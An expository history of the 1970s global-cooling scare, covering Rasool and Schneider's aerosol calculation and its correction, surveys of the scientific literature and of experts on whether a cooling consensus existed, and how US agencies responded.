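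Rasool and Schneider cited a projection that humanity's capacity to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in fifty years, and wrote that *if* this raised the haze fourfold, the cooling would follow. To get from that cooling to an ice age, they relied on simple climate models by Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers, which suggested that a temperature drop of that size, lasting a few years, could start one. They added in their last sentence that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then.

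### Why the answer changed sign

Rasool and Schneider's figure for the warming from carbon dioxide was too low. They acknowledged in a note that it was less than a third of the one Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had published in 1967. They gave three technical reasons for the difference and wrote that they cared more about the shape of the curve than about the exact warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. That was reasonable when the question was whether the Earth could turn into Venus, but less so for anyone comparing carbon dioxide with dust over the next fifty years.

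One mistake was in how Rasool and Schneider treated the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Extra carbon dioxide helps the stratosphere shed heat to space, so it cools until it gives off less. Rasool and Schneider kept its temperature fixed, so in their calculation it gave off too much heat and the air below had to warm less to restore the balance. In a 1975 paper quoted in Rabett's *The way it goes* (2010), Schneider calculated that this accounted for about 0.5°C of a 1.6°C gap between the two estimates. When he spoke to Chervin, he remembered it as a larger share, saying that leaving out the stratosphere had halved the result. James Hansen, who had helped with the aerosol part of the calculation, blamed a mistake about how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

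The other large error was to treat the haze as global, because a model with a single column has no geography. As Schneider travelled in the early 1970s to defend the paper, he learned from people making measurements that most man-made aerosols stayed over industrial regions and places where people burned vegetation. Schneider (2008), in *Climate Change: Warming Up To The Evidence*, put these areas at about 20 per cent of the Earth's surface. Barrett (1978), in *Man and Climate*, also reported that particles had clearly increased downwind of large industrial areas. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, spreads over the whole globe.

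A rough calculation shows how much these two corrections matter. If carbon dioxide doubles while aerosols increase fourfold, Rasool and Schneider's figures give 0.8°C of warming and 3.5°C of cooling, a net cooling of 2.7°C. Adding the 1.6°C gap to their carbon dioxide figure raises the warming to 2.4°C. If the thick haze covers only a fifth of the Earth, its average cooling effect is about a fifth of 3.5°C, or 0.7°C. Together, the two corrections turn the net cooling into a net warming of about 1.7°C.

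| Net change in temperature | Haze everywhere (3.5°C of cooling) | Haze over a fifth of the Earth (0.7°C of cooling) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled carbon dioxide warms by 0.8°C | −2.7°C | +0.1°C |
| Doubled carbon dioxide warms by 2.4°C | −1.1°C | +1.7°C |

Correcting only the carbon dioxide figure still gives a cooling world, while correcting only the haze makes the two effects almost cancel out. Only correcting both produces a clear warming. The physics of how a particle affects sunlight is the same in every case.

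That calculation assumes that carbon dioxide doubles, which Rasool and Schneider did not expect. They considered a rise of 10 per cent over thirty years, which warmed the Earth by 0.1°C in their model. With the corrected figure, the same rise gives about 0.3°C of warming, still less than the 0.7°C of cooling from a fourfold increase in haze across a fifth of the globe. Whether the Earth warms or cools therefore also depends on how fast each pollutant builds up.

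Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than aerosols do. Rain washes aerosol particles out of the lower air within weeks, so the amount of haze depends on current emissions, and keeping it at four times its old level means continuing to emit about four times as much. By Schneider's 2008 account, about half the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for a century or more, so the gas keeps accumulating even if emissions stop growing. Cooling from aerosols could outweigh warming from carbon dioxide for a few decades during a fast industrial expansion, but aerosol emissions would have to grow without limit for that to continue. AIP judged the exponential growth behind the ice-age scenario to be "beyond anything possible". Schneider also later realised that he had left out methane, nitrous oxide and the chlorofluorocarbons used in spray cans and refrigerators, all of which add to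 the warming.

Schneider and Mass published the revised model in November 1975, in *Volcanic Dust, Sunspots, and Temperature Trends*. They used the effects of volcanic dust to check how strongly aerosols cool the Earth. After they added an estimate of changes in the Sun's brightness, the model matched the temperatures of the past thousand years fairly well. It predicted that warming from carbon dioxide would dominate "soon after 1980".

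Schneider was proud of having corrected himself, and told Chervin that he had published what was wrong with the paper before any of his critics did. That account is a little generous, because Robert Charlson and two colleagues criticised the calculation in *Science* in 1972, the year in which Rasool and Schneider first acknowledged some of its flaws. Schneider also said that Rasool had put in the line about an ice age. Schneider and a fellow student, Zvi Galchen, later found that Budyko's and Sellers's models exaggerated how much growing snow cover adds to cooling by reflecting sunlight. So even a drop of 3.5°C was less likely to start an ice age than the paper implied.

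Scientists continued to disagree about aerosols after the correction. In 1976 Bryson and a colleague calculated that cooling from aerosols slightly outweighed warming from carbon dioxide. William Kellogg thought that dark industrial haze absorbed enough sunlight to warm the regions beneath it, and Sherwood Idso and Anthony Brazel drew a similar conclusion in 1977 after studying dusty days in Arizona. A review panel had concluded in 1975 that nobody could reliably determine the effect of aerosols on world temperature, which was probably the best answer available.

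### A test from a volcano

A volcanic eruption is a useful experiment for climate modellers because it puts a large amount of aerosols into the air at a known time. When Mount Agung erupted in 1963, it threw about three million tons of sulphur into the stratosphere, where the droplets it forms can stay for a year or more because there is no rain to wash them out. *Volcanic pollution and climate*, a study of an earlier eruption in Iceland, gives the resulting global cooling as 0.2°C.

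In *Mount Agung eruption provides test of a global climatic perturbation* (1978), Hansen, Wang and Lacis added the Agung aerosols to a simple climate model and compared the results with measured temperatures. The model's temperature changes agreed with the measurements in direction, size and delay after the eruption, both in the stratosphere and in the air below. This was good evidence that sulphate aerosols cool the surface, which some scientists had recently doubted, and that modellers could calculate by how much.

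In 1978 scientists still did not know how much industrial haze was cooling the Earth, although Peterson and colleagues write that they had sorted out the relative roles of aerosols and greenhouse gases by then. Agung's droplets had formed a thin layer high above the weather, but pollution stays lower down, where it varies from place to place and changes the clouds because water vapour condenses on the particles. In 1977 Sean Twomey calculated that extra particles make thin clouds reflect more sunlight, but most climate modellers ignored the finding for years. Aerosols are still among the largest uncertainties in forecasts of warming.

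Hansen's group had already seen the Agung measurements when they ran their model, but in 1991 they made a real prediction. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines, releasing about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, they correctly forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree for a couple of years.

### How the haze thinned

Pollution did not keep growing as Rasool and Schneider had assumed. Rich countries were already passing clean-air laws in the early 1970s, mostly to protect people's lungs. Western Europe adopted the strictest controls, and more sunlight has reached the ground there since the 1980s. Pollution kept increasing for longer in China and other developing countries, but China later cleaned up its power stations and factories too. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization tightened its limits on sulphur from ships, and the bright clouds over the main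 shipping lanes quickly decreased.

Cleaner air has caused extra warming, because aerosols had been hiding part of the effect of greenhouse gases. One research team has argued that the shipping rules alone doubled the rate of warming over the northern oceans. Others dispute figures like that, and nobody knows how much cooling the remaining aerosols still provide. If clean-air laws did avert a harmful cooling, they did so mostly by accident, and the worry now is that they have sped up warming.

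### The ice-age timetable

James Hays, John Imbrie and Nicholas Shackleton based their 1976 study on two cores of mud from the floor of the southern Indian Ocean, which gave them a record of about 450,000 years. The mud contains the shells of tiny sea creatures, and the chemistry of the shells depends partly on how much of the world's water was ice when the creatures were alive. The three scientists found that the climate had changed in cycles of about 23,000, 42,000 and 100,000 years. The shorter two match the wobble and tilt of the Earth's axis, and the longest matches changes in the shape of its orbit.

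Agreement on several separate periods is hard to attribute to chance. The forecast of a trend towards more ice in the Northern Hemisphere extended the same pattern into the future. It covered only slow changes and left out human effects.

The natural cooling trend is slow. A fall of 10°C, the upper end of the National Research Council's range for the last ice age, would be 0.2°C per century if spread evenly over 5,000 years. Even this fairly extreme cooling is half the warming that Hansen found in the past century, and a small fraction of what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

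Scientists still disagree about when the next glaciation would naturally begin. Some calculations put it about 50,000 years away, because the Earth's orbit is becoming unusually close to circular and the variations in sunlight are weak. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Stephen Barker and colleagues matched past glaciations to the orbital cycles and estimated about 10,000 years. Both dates are later than the trend Hays and his colleagues described would imply, and both assume an atmosphere without the carbon dioxide that people have added.

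### The evidence for warming

The idea that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth was much older than the cooling scare. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by 5 to 6°C. He was not worried, because he thought this would take 3,000 years of burning fuel. For decades afterwards scientists argued about whether the gas was accumulating. By 1965 Keeling's measurements had settled the question by showing that carbon dioxide was rising steadily, and far faster than Arrhenius had expected.

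Scientists used models to estimate the size of the effect. Manabe and Wetherald worked at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, an American government research centre. Their 1967 model, like Rasool and Schneider's, was a single column of air, but they let the stratosphere cool. Doubling carbon dioxide in this model produced a little over 2°C of warming. In 1975 they published results from a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, and Rabett (2020) quotes some of their conclusions. In the model, the lower air warmed, and it warmed two to three times as much in high latitudes, where melting snow exposes darker ground. Rain and evaporation increased. The stratosphere cooled, which gave later scientists a way to check the cause of warming, because a brighter Sun would be expected to warm the stratosphere as well.

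Broecker's forecast of a pronounced warming within about a decade, the best-known warming forecast of the 1970s, drew on this research. In *Climatic change* he proposed that a natural cooling since 1940 had more than cancelled the warming from carbon dioxide, and that this would end once the natural cooling reached its lowest point. He cited the 1975 paper by Schneider, who had also co-written the best-known cooling paper. In the 1975 paper, Schneider reviewed the estimates for carbon dioxide and explained why his own had been too low.

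Broecker was right about the timing, but he was partly lucky. Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about global warming, notes that he omitted aerosols and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. Over the next forty years, these two omissions roughly cancelled out. His natural cycles were also inaccurate, and the pollution he had set aside turned out to have caused much of the cooling. Schneider once told Chervin that anyone can get the right answer by chance, and that scientists should judge a forecast by its reasoning. By that standard, Broecker's forecast handled carbon dioxide well but explained the cooling poorly.

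In 1975 the obvious weakness in the evidence for warming was that the Northern Hemisphere had been getting colder. Scientists had measured the increase in carbon dioxide but had only calculated its effect. They had also measured the cooling, but they had not agreed on its cause, so it was a weaker basis for a forecast. Still, newspaper readers had some reason to expect more cooling, since temperatures had been falling. As late as 1981 Hansen and his colleagues called the lack of warming to match the rise in carbon dioxide the major difficulty in accepting the carbon dioxide theory. They predicted that warming was very likely in the 1980s and would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century, which it did.

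### Which of the cooling claims were true

Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had indeed fallen since about 1940. The world as a whole had cooled only slightly, but scientists at the time had too few readings from the Southern Hemisphere to know the difference. In 1973 Bryson told the senators that northern temperatures would probably keep falling for at least four decades, but they stopped falling within a few years.

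Man-made aerosols do cool the Earth, and they helped cause the mid-century dip in temperature, as Bryson suggested before he had good evidence. Rasool and Schneider forecast an ice age only if aerosols rose fourfold across the globe, which never happened. That alone does not make their whole calculation false. A reply to a reader who quoted the paper at RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, confirmed that a large increase in aerosols would cool the planet. But the forecast was flawed even on its own terms, because Rasool and Schneider underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide and relied on models in which ice ages started too easily.

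The claim that the present interglacial will end was also conditional, and in that form it still holds, though the expected date is now later. Emiliani's warning of runaway glaciation "soon" and Hays's view that glaciers might reach Long Island within a few centuries had much less support. The orbital cycles gave no reason to expect an ice age so early, and neither man had an established mechanism that could produce one so quickly.

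## Whether scientists agreed that cooling was coming

People who cite the cooling scare to cast doubt on a later warning need more evidence than a few alarming magazine articles. If only a handful of scientists expected cooling, the episode is a poor precedent for a warning that most researchers in a field endorse. Their argument is much stronger if there was a scientific consensus, meaning broad agreement among the researchers who worked on the question. A consensus can include some dissenters, but it requires more than a bare majority, and there is no agreed threshold.

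There are four usual ways to look for a scientific consensus: counting papers, counting citations, surveying experts, and reading official panels' assessments. All of them can mislead. A count of papers depends on how the compiler searches for and sorts them, and scientists often cite papers they think are wrong. An official panel answers its sponsor's question, which may not be the one a historian cares about. A survey depends on who replies. Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione estimated in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* (1992) that fewer than one in ten of the scientists who read their invitation filled in the questionnaire.

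### Seventy-one papers

The best-known count is by Peterson and colleagues. They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, for papers from 1965 to 1979. Their main search terms were "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They also followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. This made the list fuller, but repeating the search would not reproduce it exactly. They excluded conference proceedings but included a few prestigious official reports.

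The three men counted only papers about the climate over the next few decades to a century, or about something that would affect it on that timescale. This excluded forecasts of an ice age several thousand years away. Most of the remaining papers gave no temperature for a particular date, so the men classified them partly by implication. Because scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and man-made aerosols were increasing, a paper that calculated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper, and one that calculated the cooling from man-made aerosols counted as a cooling paper. A paper was neutral if it projected no change, discussed both influences without saying which would be stronger, or concluded that too little was known. The survey left out influences that nobody clearly expected to grow soon, such as volcanic eruptions and large fleets of supersonic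 aircraft.

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7 (10%) | 20 (28%) | 44 (62%) |
| Papers, without the neutral ones | 14% | – | 86% |
| Citations up to 1983 | 325 (12%) | 424 (15%) | 2,043 (73%) |
| Citations, without the neutral papers | 14% | – | 86% |

The citation counts add very little to the paper counts. The average cooling paper and the average warming paper were each cited 46 times, so without the neutral papers, each side's share of the citations is the same as its share of the papers. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper accounted for 144 of the 325 cooling citations, and some of those came from critics. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 model was cited 306 times, nearly as often as all seven cooling papers together.

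Many of the 44 warming papers are calculations of what carbon dioxide would do by itself, not forecasts of a warmer world. The count is therefore better evidence of what scientists were working on than of what they expected. But Peterson and colleagues were testing a narrow claim, that scientists agreed cooling was imminent. They wrote that if such a consensus existed, many papers would project cooling and none would project warming. That test is stricter than most people would apply, but only seven of the 71 papers projected cooling, too few to show a consensus even by a much looser one.

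### The longer lists

In 2016 Kenneth Richard, who writes for the sceptical blog NoTricksZone, published a list of 285 papers that he said showed a robust cooling consensus. He argued that the scare was mainly about the cooling that had already happened and the harm it was doing, and only partly about the future. That fairly describes much of the press coverage, but it doesn't show that scientists agreed more cooling was coming, because even researchers who expected warming accepted that temperatures had fallen.

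Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, examined the list for the website Skeptical Science. Richard had extended the period to 1960–1989, had not said how he searched, and had added no warming or neutral papers. Three papers appeared twice. About a quarter of the papers in the earlier survey were also on his list, all now classed as cooling. Kirtley also looked at some of the 35 papers Richard had chosen as samples. One was about prehistoric mammals and mentioned that armadillos had recently disappeared from the northern part of their range after some long, cold winters. Another was about a shrinking gap between daily high and low temperatures, which can happen while the climate warms.

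Six months later, McFarlane (2018) made a more careful attempt in *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth*. He combined Richard's list with the earlier survey, removed many of Richard's papers as irrelevant or outside the years 1965 to 1979, and added two he had found himself. He sorted the papers by whether the author expected the cooling of the previous decades to continue, and moved 16 of Richard's papers out of the cooling group. He ended with 190 papers, of which 86 were cooling, 58 neutral and 46 warming. Without the neutral papers, 65 per cent were cooling, which he called an overwhelming consensus.

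McFarlane had some good criticisms of the original survey. The survey included only one paper from *Quaternary Research*, a journal for people who study the ice ages, and he found 19 more in that journal, 15 of which he classed as cooling. He also objected that the survey left out supersonic aircraft. Several scientists in the early 1970s assumed there would be a fleet of 500, whose exhaust might cool the Earth, and it was not obvious then that the fleet would never fly.

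The source of the extra papers is the problem. He published his changes to the earlier survey's classifications, so we can separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the papers he added. The two middle rows below are calculated from his figures, assuming he kept all 71 of the original papers.

| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 71 papers, as Peterson and colleagues sorted them | 7 | 20 | 44 |
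| The same 71, with McFarlane's changes | 14 | 20 | 37 |
| The 119 papers McFarlane added | 72 | 38 | 9 |
| McFarlane's total | 86 | 58 | 46 |

His changes to the original 71 papers all favored cooling and doubled the number of cooling papers, but warming papers still outnumbered them by more than two to one. The reversal comes entirely from the papers he added, nearly all of which came from a list Richard had compiled to show that scientists believed in cooling. Adding them can prove that the first survey missed papers, but it can't show what share of the literature predicted cooling, because nobody searched as hard for missed warming papers.

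McFarlane reports that cooling papers outnumbered warming ones by 85 to 15 per cent between 1968 and 1976, which is hard to reconcile with his own totals. Even if all 86 cooling papers fell in those nine years, that split would allow only 15 warming papers. The earlier survey lists 22 for the period, and his published changes remove five, leaving 17. Unless he dropped others without listing them, the split in his collection was probably nearer three to one.

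Three to one would still be a large majority, and it is the critics' strongest figure. Over the whole period, though, 104 of his 190 papers were neutral or predicted warming, so fewer than half predicted cooling, even in a collection that leaned towards cooling. May (2020) repeated the result and accurately described the 65 per cent as the share of papers "that offered an opinion". That percentage leaves out scientists who said they did not know which way the climate would go, and their uncertainty is evidence against a consensus.

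### One paper, three verdicts

George Benton's two-page paper of 1970 can be classified as cooling, warming or neutral, depending on the sorting rule. Benton reported the cooling since 1940. He also wrote that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C by 2000 if it kept rising at the same rate, and that volcanoes probably had a greater effect than man-made pollutants. Richard quoted the past cooling and filed the paper under cooling. Peterson and colleagues filed it under warming, presumably because of the calculation for 2000. McFarlane weighed the past cooling and the projected warming together and called the paper neutral.

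If the question is what Benton expected, his paper can reasonably be classed as neutral or warming, but not as cooling. A rule that classed papers as cooling because they described past cooling would also count Wallace Broecker's 1975 forecast of warming as cooling.

William Sellers calculated in 1969 that a drop of 2 to 5 per cent in the Sun's output could start another ice age, and that growing industrial activity might eventually melt the ice caps and leave the world about 14°C warmer. McFarlane called his paper neutral because it has one result in each direction. But both results were conditional, and while industry was already growing, nobody had good reason to expect the Sun to dim by that much. A compiler who classifies papers by the conditions people expected to be met will put this one under warming, as the original survey did.

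The third case is a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and others on how clearing land changes the amount of sunlight the ground reflects. They estimated that if land use kept changing at the same rate, this would cool the world by about 1°C by the end of the twenty-first century, "at least partially compensating" for the warming from carbon dioxide. McFarlane moved the paper from neutral to cooling. That seems wrong by his own test, because Sagan and his colleagues said that this cooling would offset some or all of the warming, not that the world would get colder.

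The critics have a good case on at least one paper. In 1972 George Kukla wrote that a new glacial pattern of sunlight had just begun and that global temperatures might eventually drop by about 1°C in the next hundred years. This is a forecast of cooling on a time scale the survey covered, although Kukla called his extrapolation somewhat speculative. Kirtley conceded that the survey may have missed it. Adding it would make eight cooling papers out of 72. There may well be others among the papers from *Quaternary Research*. Kirtley could not have assessed those because he wrote before that recount appeared. Some of them concern ice ages several thousand years off, and someone would have to reread each paper to find out how many belong in the cooling count.

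### Nineteen climatologists and a graph

The National Defense University, an American military college, surveyed experts to learn whether the climate would upset the world's food supply, and published the results in February 1978 as *Climate change to the year 2000*. Johnson (1983) explains in *The World Grain Economy and Climate Change to the Year 2000* that critics had faulted officials for ignoring climatologists' warnings. The college's staff decided that policy could not wait for the science to settle, so they collected expert judgements as probabilities. A few scientists refused to take part because they thought such figures would not be respectable or that people would misuse them.

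The organisers posted a questionnaire to 28 people and got 24 back. Johnson dates it to 1976 and Peterson and colleagues to 1977, after that year's severe winter. The main question showed J. Murray Mitchell's graph of temperatures from the equator to 80° north and asked each expert to extend it to 2000 with three lines. The temperature was to have an even chance of ending up above or below the middle line, a one-in-ten chance of ending up below the low line, and a one-in-ten chance of ending up above the high line. Nineteen did so, and the organisers sorted them into five groups.

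| Group | Change by 2000 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Large cooling | 0.3 to 1.2°C colder | 1 |
| Moderate cooling | 0.05 to 0.3°C colder | 3 |
| Same as the last 30 years | 0.05°C colder to 0.25°C warmer | 10 |
| Moderate warming | 0.25 to 0.6°C warmer | 4 |
| Large warming | 0.6 to 1.8°C warmer | 1 |

The organisers drew the boundaries between the groups so that the probabilities would be symmetrical: 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10 per cent. The symmetry is therefore not evidence that the panel was evenly balanced between cooling and warming. The temperatures lean towards warming, since the middle group is centred on a rise of 0.1°C and the warm end of the range stretches further than the cold end. The report is referring to this lean when it says that the panel collectively tended to expect slight warming.

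In *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985), Stewart and Glantz set out serious faults in the survey. The organisers chose the panel for its range of views, so the numbers in each group don't represent the profession. Most of the members had not trained as climatologists. The graph's printed scale ran only from 0.2°C below to 0.8°C above the level of the early 1880s, which discouraged extreme answers. Starting every line from the latest temperature probably also kept answers close to it. The organisers then averaged the replies, which Stewart and Glantz said "gives the impression of consensus where none exists". One of the organisers told them that the original replies had been destroyed, so nobody can redo the averaging.

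Most of these faults would push the answers towards the middle, so the survey is weak evidence that experts expected little change. The answers also lean only slightly towards warming, which could easily be due to the choice of panel. The survey is better evidence on whether experts agreed that cooling was coming. Only four of the 19 were in the cooling groups, and a panel picked for diversity would be unlikely to include so few if nearly everyone in the field expected the world to get colder. By Kirtley's reading of the later records, global temperatures in 2000 were about 0.3 to 0.5°C above those of the 1970s, roughly the rise that the four people in the moderate warming group had expected.

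### The Charney panel

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer models of the atmosphere. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent check on the studies of carbon dioxide. The panel's report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), addressed one question, which was how well anyone could project the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to increase on a known schedule.

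The panel found no reason to doubt that the climate would change and no reason to think the change would be negligible. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and noted that the oceans would delay the visible effects by absorbing heat. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the work, wrote in his foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." He also wrote that the panel had generally reaffirmed the consensus of earlier studies that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth.

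The report is strong evidence that leading scientists agreed on the direction and rough size of carbon dioxide's effect, but only indirect evidence of how they expected that effect to compare with other influences on climate. The panel's job was to assess carbon dioxide, so its members could have left out aerosols even if they had thought them important. Peterson and colleagues therefore put too much weight on the fact that the report never mentions cooling, aerosols or ice ages as threats.

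In a lecture to the Royal Society in April 1978, John Mason of the British Meteorological Office compared the main influences on climate, including changes in the Earth's orbit, aerosols and greenhouse gases. He concluded that greenhouse gases had by far the largest effect.

### From disagreement to agreement

The share of warming papers rose sharply between 1965 and 1979. In the table that Peterson and colleagues published, 5 of the 28 papers up to 1974 were cooling, 10 were neutral and 13 were warming. Of the 43 papers from 1975 onwards, 2 were cooling, 10 were neutral and 31 were warming. Warming papers therefore rose from less than half of the total in the first ten years to nearly three-quarters in the last five. McFarlane found a shift in the same direction. Warming papers were a small minority in his collection up to 1976 but slightly outnumbered cooling papers from 1977 to 1979. The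 shift is probably real, because he and Peterson's group had opposite aims and used different rules.

The strongest evidence for a cooling consensus in the early 1970s comes from Stewart and Glantz of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a leading American laboratory. Writing only about ten years later, they said that one could "effectively argue" that the prevailing view in those years was that the Earth was moving toward a new ice age. Richard understandably quoted the passage. It deserves some weight because they were close to the field, but they cited no count or survey. The field also seems to have been divided, since earlier in the same article they described a heated debate in journals and at meetings over whether the climate was warming or cooling, in which each side could find evidence in the scientific literature.

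Specialists in the ice ages came closer to agreement. The climatologist Hermann Flohn reported in 1974 that a large majority at one symposium thought the natural end of the present interglacial was "undoubtedly near". They were setting aside possible human effects, and geologists can use "near" for something a long time away. The National Science Board, which advises the American government on research, took a similar view of the natural trend in 1972 and put the next glacial age some 20,000 years off. But it added that human activity had possibly, or even likely, already changed the course of the climate, and that scientists could estimate the direction of the effects but not their size.

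Scientists in the 1970s very probably did not agree that cooling was imminent. Both counts of papers and the one survey of experts contradict that claim, and the official assessments don't support it either. The evidence is nearly as strong that scientists were seriously uncertain in the early years. It is less clear which view was more common then, because the first count includes only 28 papers up to 1974 and the larger collection is lopsided. A careful search that included the ice-age journals might well find more cooling papers than warming ones for a few of those years.

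By the end of the decade most researchers thought warming the likelier outcome. That is also the conclusion of the American Institute of Physics account, which adds that scientists expected the warming to become evident only around 2000. They had not agreed on how large or how fast it would be, and some of that disagreement lasted. In the winter of 1991–92, Stewart and colleagues asked 118 scientists whether there was "little doubt among scientists" that global temperature would increase, and 62 per cent agreed while 31 per cent disagreed. Those scientists had volunteered, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the agreement of 1979 was still incomplete.

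## What governments were told and what they did

A false warning does little harm if it only leads to some extra research, but a great deal if it leads a government to reorganise its farms or fuel supply. American officials heard several warnings about cooling between 1972 and 1975, and their surviving records show roughly what they did.

### The letter to Nixon

In January 1972, 42 scientists from America and Europe met at Brown University in Rhode Island to discuss how and when the present interglacial would end. On 3 December George Kukla and R. K. Matthews, who chaired Brown's geology department, wrote to President Nixon about the meeting's conclusions. They told him that a worldwide deterioration of the climate, much larger than any that civilised people had lived through, "is a very real possibility and indeed may be due very soon". They attributed it to natural causes of the kind that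 had produced the last ice age. They expected shorter growing seasons, first in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and more floods, snowstorms and killing frosts. Fabius Maximus' *An important letter sent to the President*, a blog post, reprints most of the letter.

Kukla and Matthews admitted that they could not date the change or judge how far human activity would interfere with it. But they wrote that the northern cooling might be its beginning and was fast enough to bring glacial temperatures in about a century. The claimed speed looks exaggerated, because at the rate Douglas reported, the Northern Hemisphere would cool by less than 2°C in a century, far short of ice-age cold. Kukla's own paper of that year suggested only about 1°C.

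Nixon's staff had already heard that the climate might warm. In 1969 his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote a memo, which the National Security Archive has published, on the warming that carbon dioxide might cause. He thought it could raise the sea by ten feet: "Goodbye New York." He added that dust might offset the warming, and suggested starting with a worldwide monitoring system. Hubert Heffner of the White House science office replied that the matter deserved a look, but that he kept finding "two classes of doom-sayers", one predicting cooling and the other warming.

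The White House passed the Kukla and Matthews letter to the State Department, which sent it to the Interdepartmental Committee for Atmospheric Sciences, the body that coordinated the government's atmospheric research. Early in 1973 the committee set up a panel and gave it until 30 September to reply. The committee's reply, *Report of The Ad Hoc Panel on the Present Interglacial* (1974), came out nearly a year late. The panel sent with it a proposal for a national climate programme, which both the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wanted to run. On 1 August 1974 the White House asked the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, to chair a new subcommittee on climate change.

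Reeves, Gemmill and colleagues (*Global Cooling, the Cold War*, 2005) say that the letter triggered the effort to create the programme. They worked for NOAA and interviewed people who had taken part, so they were well informed but may have been partial to this account. The dates support their account of how the planning began, because the committee set up its panel months before Bryson testified to the Senate. But the food crisis probably made the planning seem urgent. In August 1974 the White House wrote that recent changes in climate had had "unanticipated impacts on key national programs and policies", which seems to refer more to grain prices than to glaciers.

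### Two studies by the CIA

Bryson was meanwhile making his own case in Washington. In October 1973, Senator Hubert Humphrey asked him whether other academics shared his views. Bryson avoided the question and said that at most three small groups in the country, including his own, were studying how the climate would change and affect farming. Naylor writes that this gave the "blatantly false" impression that Bryson had almost a monopoly on the subject. In June 1974, officials invited him to informal talks on climate and food.

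In August 1974 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) completed two studies that relied heavily on his work. One of them, *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974), is mainly about whether poor countries could feed themselves, and its first 25 pages assume normal weather. The introduction reports a "growing consensus among leading climatologists" that the world was cooling. Later the study says more cautiously that "a number of climatologists are in agreement that the northern hemisphere, at least", was growing cooler, though these scientists could not explain why or predict how far it would go.

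That agreement was about cooling that thermometers had already recorded, which most researchers accepted. The forecast of further cooling had much less support. The analysts cited the British climatologist Hubert Lamb, who had looked at 27 forecasting methods and found that 22 predicted cooling for the rest of the century. His count doesn't show how many scientists expected cooling or whether any of the methods worked. The analysts took their explanation from Bryson, whose theory fills a six-page annex. They also printed a graph of a thousand years of Icelandic temperatures, a record that Bryson had shown to the senators.

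Even Bryson's theory, as the analysts presented it, predicted only a return to something like the climate of the nineteenth century, not an ice age. He thought it would be at least 40 to 60 years before the weather was as favorable again. The analysts were more interested in how this would affect the balance of power. The United States already supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports, and they wrote that in bad years in a colder world it would have "virtual life and death power" over the hungry. At worst they foresaw mass migration backed by force, and they did not rule out nuclear blackmail.

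The CIA did not adopt any of this as its official position, according to a note at the front of the study. The analysts admitted in a footnote that the agency's Office of Economic Research disagreed. Its staff thought scientists knew too little about climate change and its effect on farming to justify discussing the possible harm.

The other study, *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*, considered whether the agency could use climate forecasts. It was less cautious. According to the text on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, the study began by stating that the West's foremost climatologists "have confirmed recent reports" of a harmful change in the world's climate. It then cited a forecast from the University of Wisconsin, where Bryson worked, that the climate was returning to that of 1600 to 1850, which it described as a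 time of drought, famine and political unrest. After accepting these claims, it asked whether the agency could depend on climatologists to predict the future accurately.

Morabito (2009), in *The CIA's 'global cooling' files*, described this second document to *Spectator* readers as "never made public before" and remarked that it even mentioned a consensus. But Naylor describes it as publicly released, and *Quadrant*, an Australian magazine, has reprinted an old newspaper story about the release of a CIA report on the climate, apparently this one. The analysts who wrote about food cited no count or survey of climatologists to support the claim of a consensus, and both groups took their main forecast from one controversial man.

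### What the Academy asked for

The National Academy of Sciences panel, which included J. Murray Mitchell, Wallace Broecker and Syukuro Manabe, looked at much the same evidence and concluded that nobody could yet forecast the climate. In the foreword to its 1975 report, Verner Suomi wrote that "we do not have a good quantitative understanding of our climate machine" and that, without one, it did not seem possible to predict either short-term variations or larger long-term changes. The panel added that in many cases researchers did not know enough "to pose the key questions".

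Like Bryson, the panel thought the climate of recent decades had been highly abnormal, and it wrote that the country could not afford to be unprepared for "either a natural or man-made climatic catastrophe". But while Bryson had told senators which way temperatures would move for the next four decades, the panel treated the same uncertainty as a reason to find out more.

The panel proposed a national research programme with three main parts. One group of researchers would collect and analyse climate records, including those from tree rings and sea-floor mud. Another would monitor conditions such as the Sun's output, ice cover and sea surface temperature, and could serve as "a national watchdog for climatic change". The third part was to develop computer models that treated the air and the oceans together. The panel also wanted studies of how climate changes affected food, water and energy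 supplies.

The panel asked for research money for satellites, records and models that would be useful whether the world got colder or warmer. The government could therefore act on the report without assuming that the world would cool.

### Research and very little else

The government mostly followed that advice, but slowly. In December 1974 the new subcommittee produced a plan for a climate programme, including a centre to analyse current changes in the climate, which it hoped to open in 1976. Donald Gilman of the National Weather Service drafted a budget of $1.4 million and 24 posts for the first year, with another $700,000 and eight posts in the second. The Climate Analysis Center opened in spring 1979 as part of the Weather Service and is now called the Climate Prediction Center.

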